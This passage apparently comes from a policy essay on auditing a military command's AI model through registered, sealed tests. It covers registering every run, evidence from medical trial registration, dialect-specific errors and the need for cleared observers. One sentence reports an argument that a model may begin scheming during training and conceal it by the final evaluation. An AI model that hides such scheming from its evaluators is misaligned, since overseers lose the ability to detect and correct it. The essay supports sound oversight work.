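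The register must also include runs that crash or that someone stops early. Otherwise, the command could abandon a test that was going badly without recording it. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) proposes a way to audit AI research agents in which every audit counts against a fixed allowance for error once it starts, even if it is never finished. Unregistered practice runs are harder to prevent. The nonprofit could count them if the tests ran in an enclave that required its approval for each run, and if the command had no other copy of the questions.

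*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that registration matters more when an AI experiment costs a dollar and takes half a minute, though some researchers think it is pointless in such cases. Cheap runs make it easier to keep trying until one works. The paper also recommends that researchers disclose their pilot runs.

Medicine offers some evidence that registration changes results. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large, government-funded trials of heart disease treatments. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later, when researchers had to register their trials. Other changes in medicine may explain part of the drop. Compliance also takes time. *Registration of published randomized trials* estimates that the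 registered share of published trials rose from 25% in 2005 to only 52% in 2015. AI testing is much further behind. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out a registration procedure for AI tests, but *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting scheme, found no registration on record for any of 635 benchmarks.

### What still takes a cleared person

The nonprofit could learn from a well-run sealed test how often a particular version of the model misread a particular sample of reports. Someone with access would still have to check that the sample resembled the command's real work and that the answer key was right. If the analysts who wrote the key had also mistaken the bus for a troop carrier, the model's error would be scored as correct.

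A score also doesn't show what kind of mistakes the model makes. An 8% error rate might come from scattered mistakes or from one dialect that the model nearly always misreads, which would be far more dangerous for the people who speak it. The nonprofit could ask for separate scores by dialect, but only if it had thought of dialect beforehand. A cleared tester can read the wrong answers and follow up on a pattern that nobody expected.

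Answering the nonprofit's other question, how often operators catch the model's mistakes, also requires an observer. Cleared staff could slip invented reports into a training exercise and record what the operators did, but somebody would have to judge whether the exercise was realistic. Using invented reports during real operations could get people killed. If the developer had trained the model on classified data, a cleared person would also have to examine that data and the intermediate versions of the model. According to MINT Research, Apollo Research has argued that a model may start scheming partway through training and hide it by the final test.

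GAO or the Pentagon's inspector general could supply the observer, while the nonprofit's uncleared staff wrote the test and analysed the scores. At the invented leak odds of one in a thousand per tester per year, using two cleared testers from the nonprofit instead of twelve would cut the yearly risk from 1.2% to 0.2%. The command would then have a weaker security reason to refuse the test, but without a law like the one GAO would need, it could still refuse.
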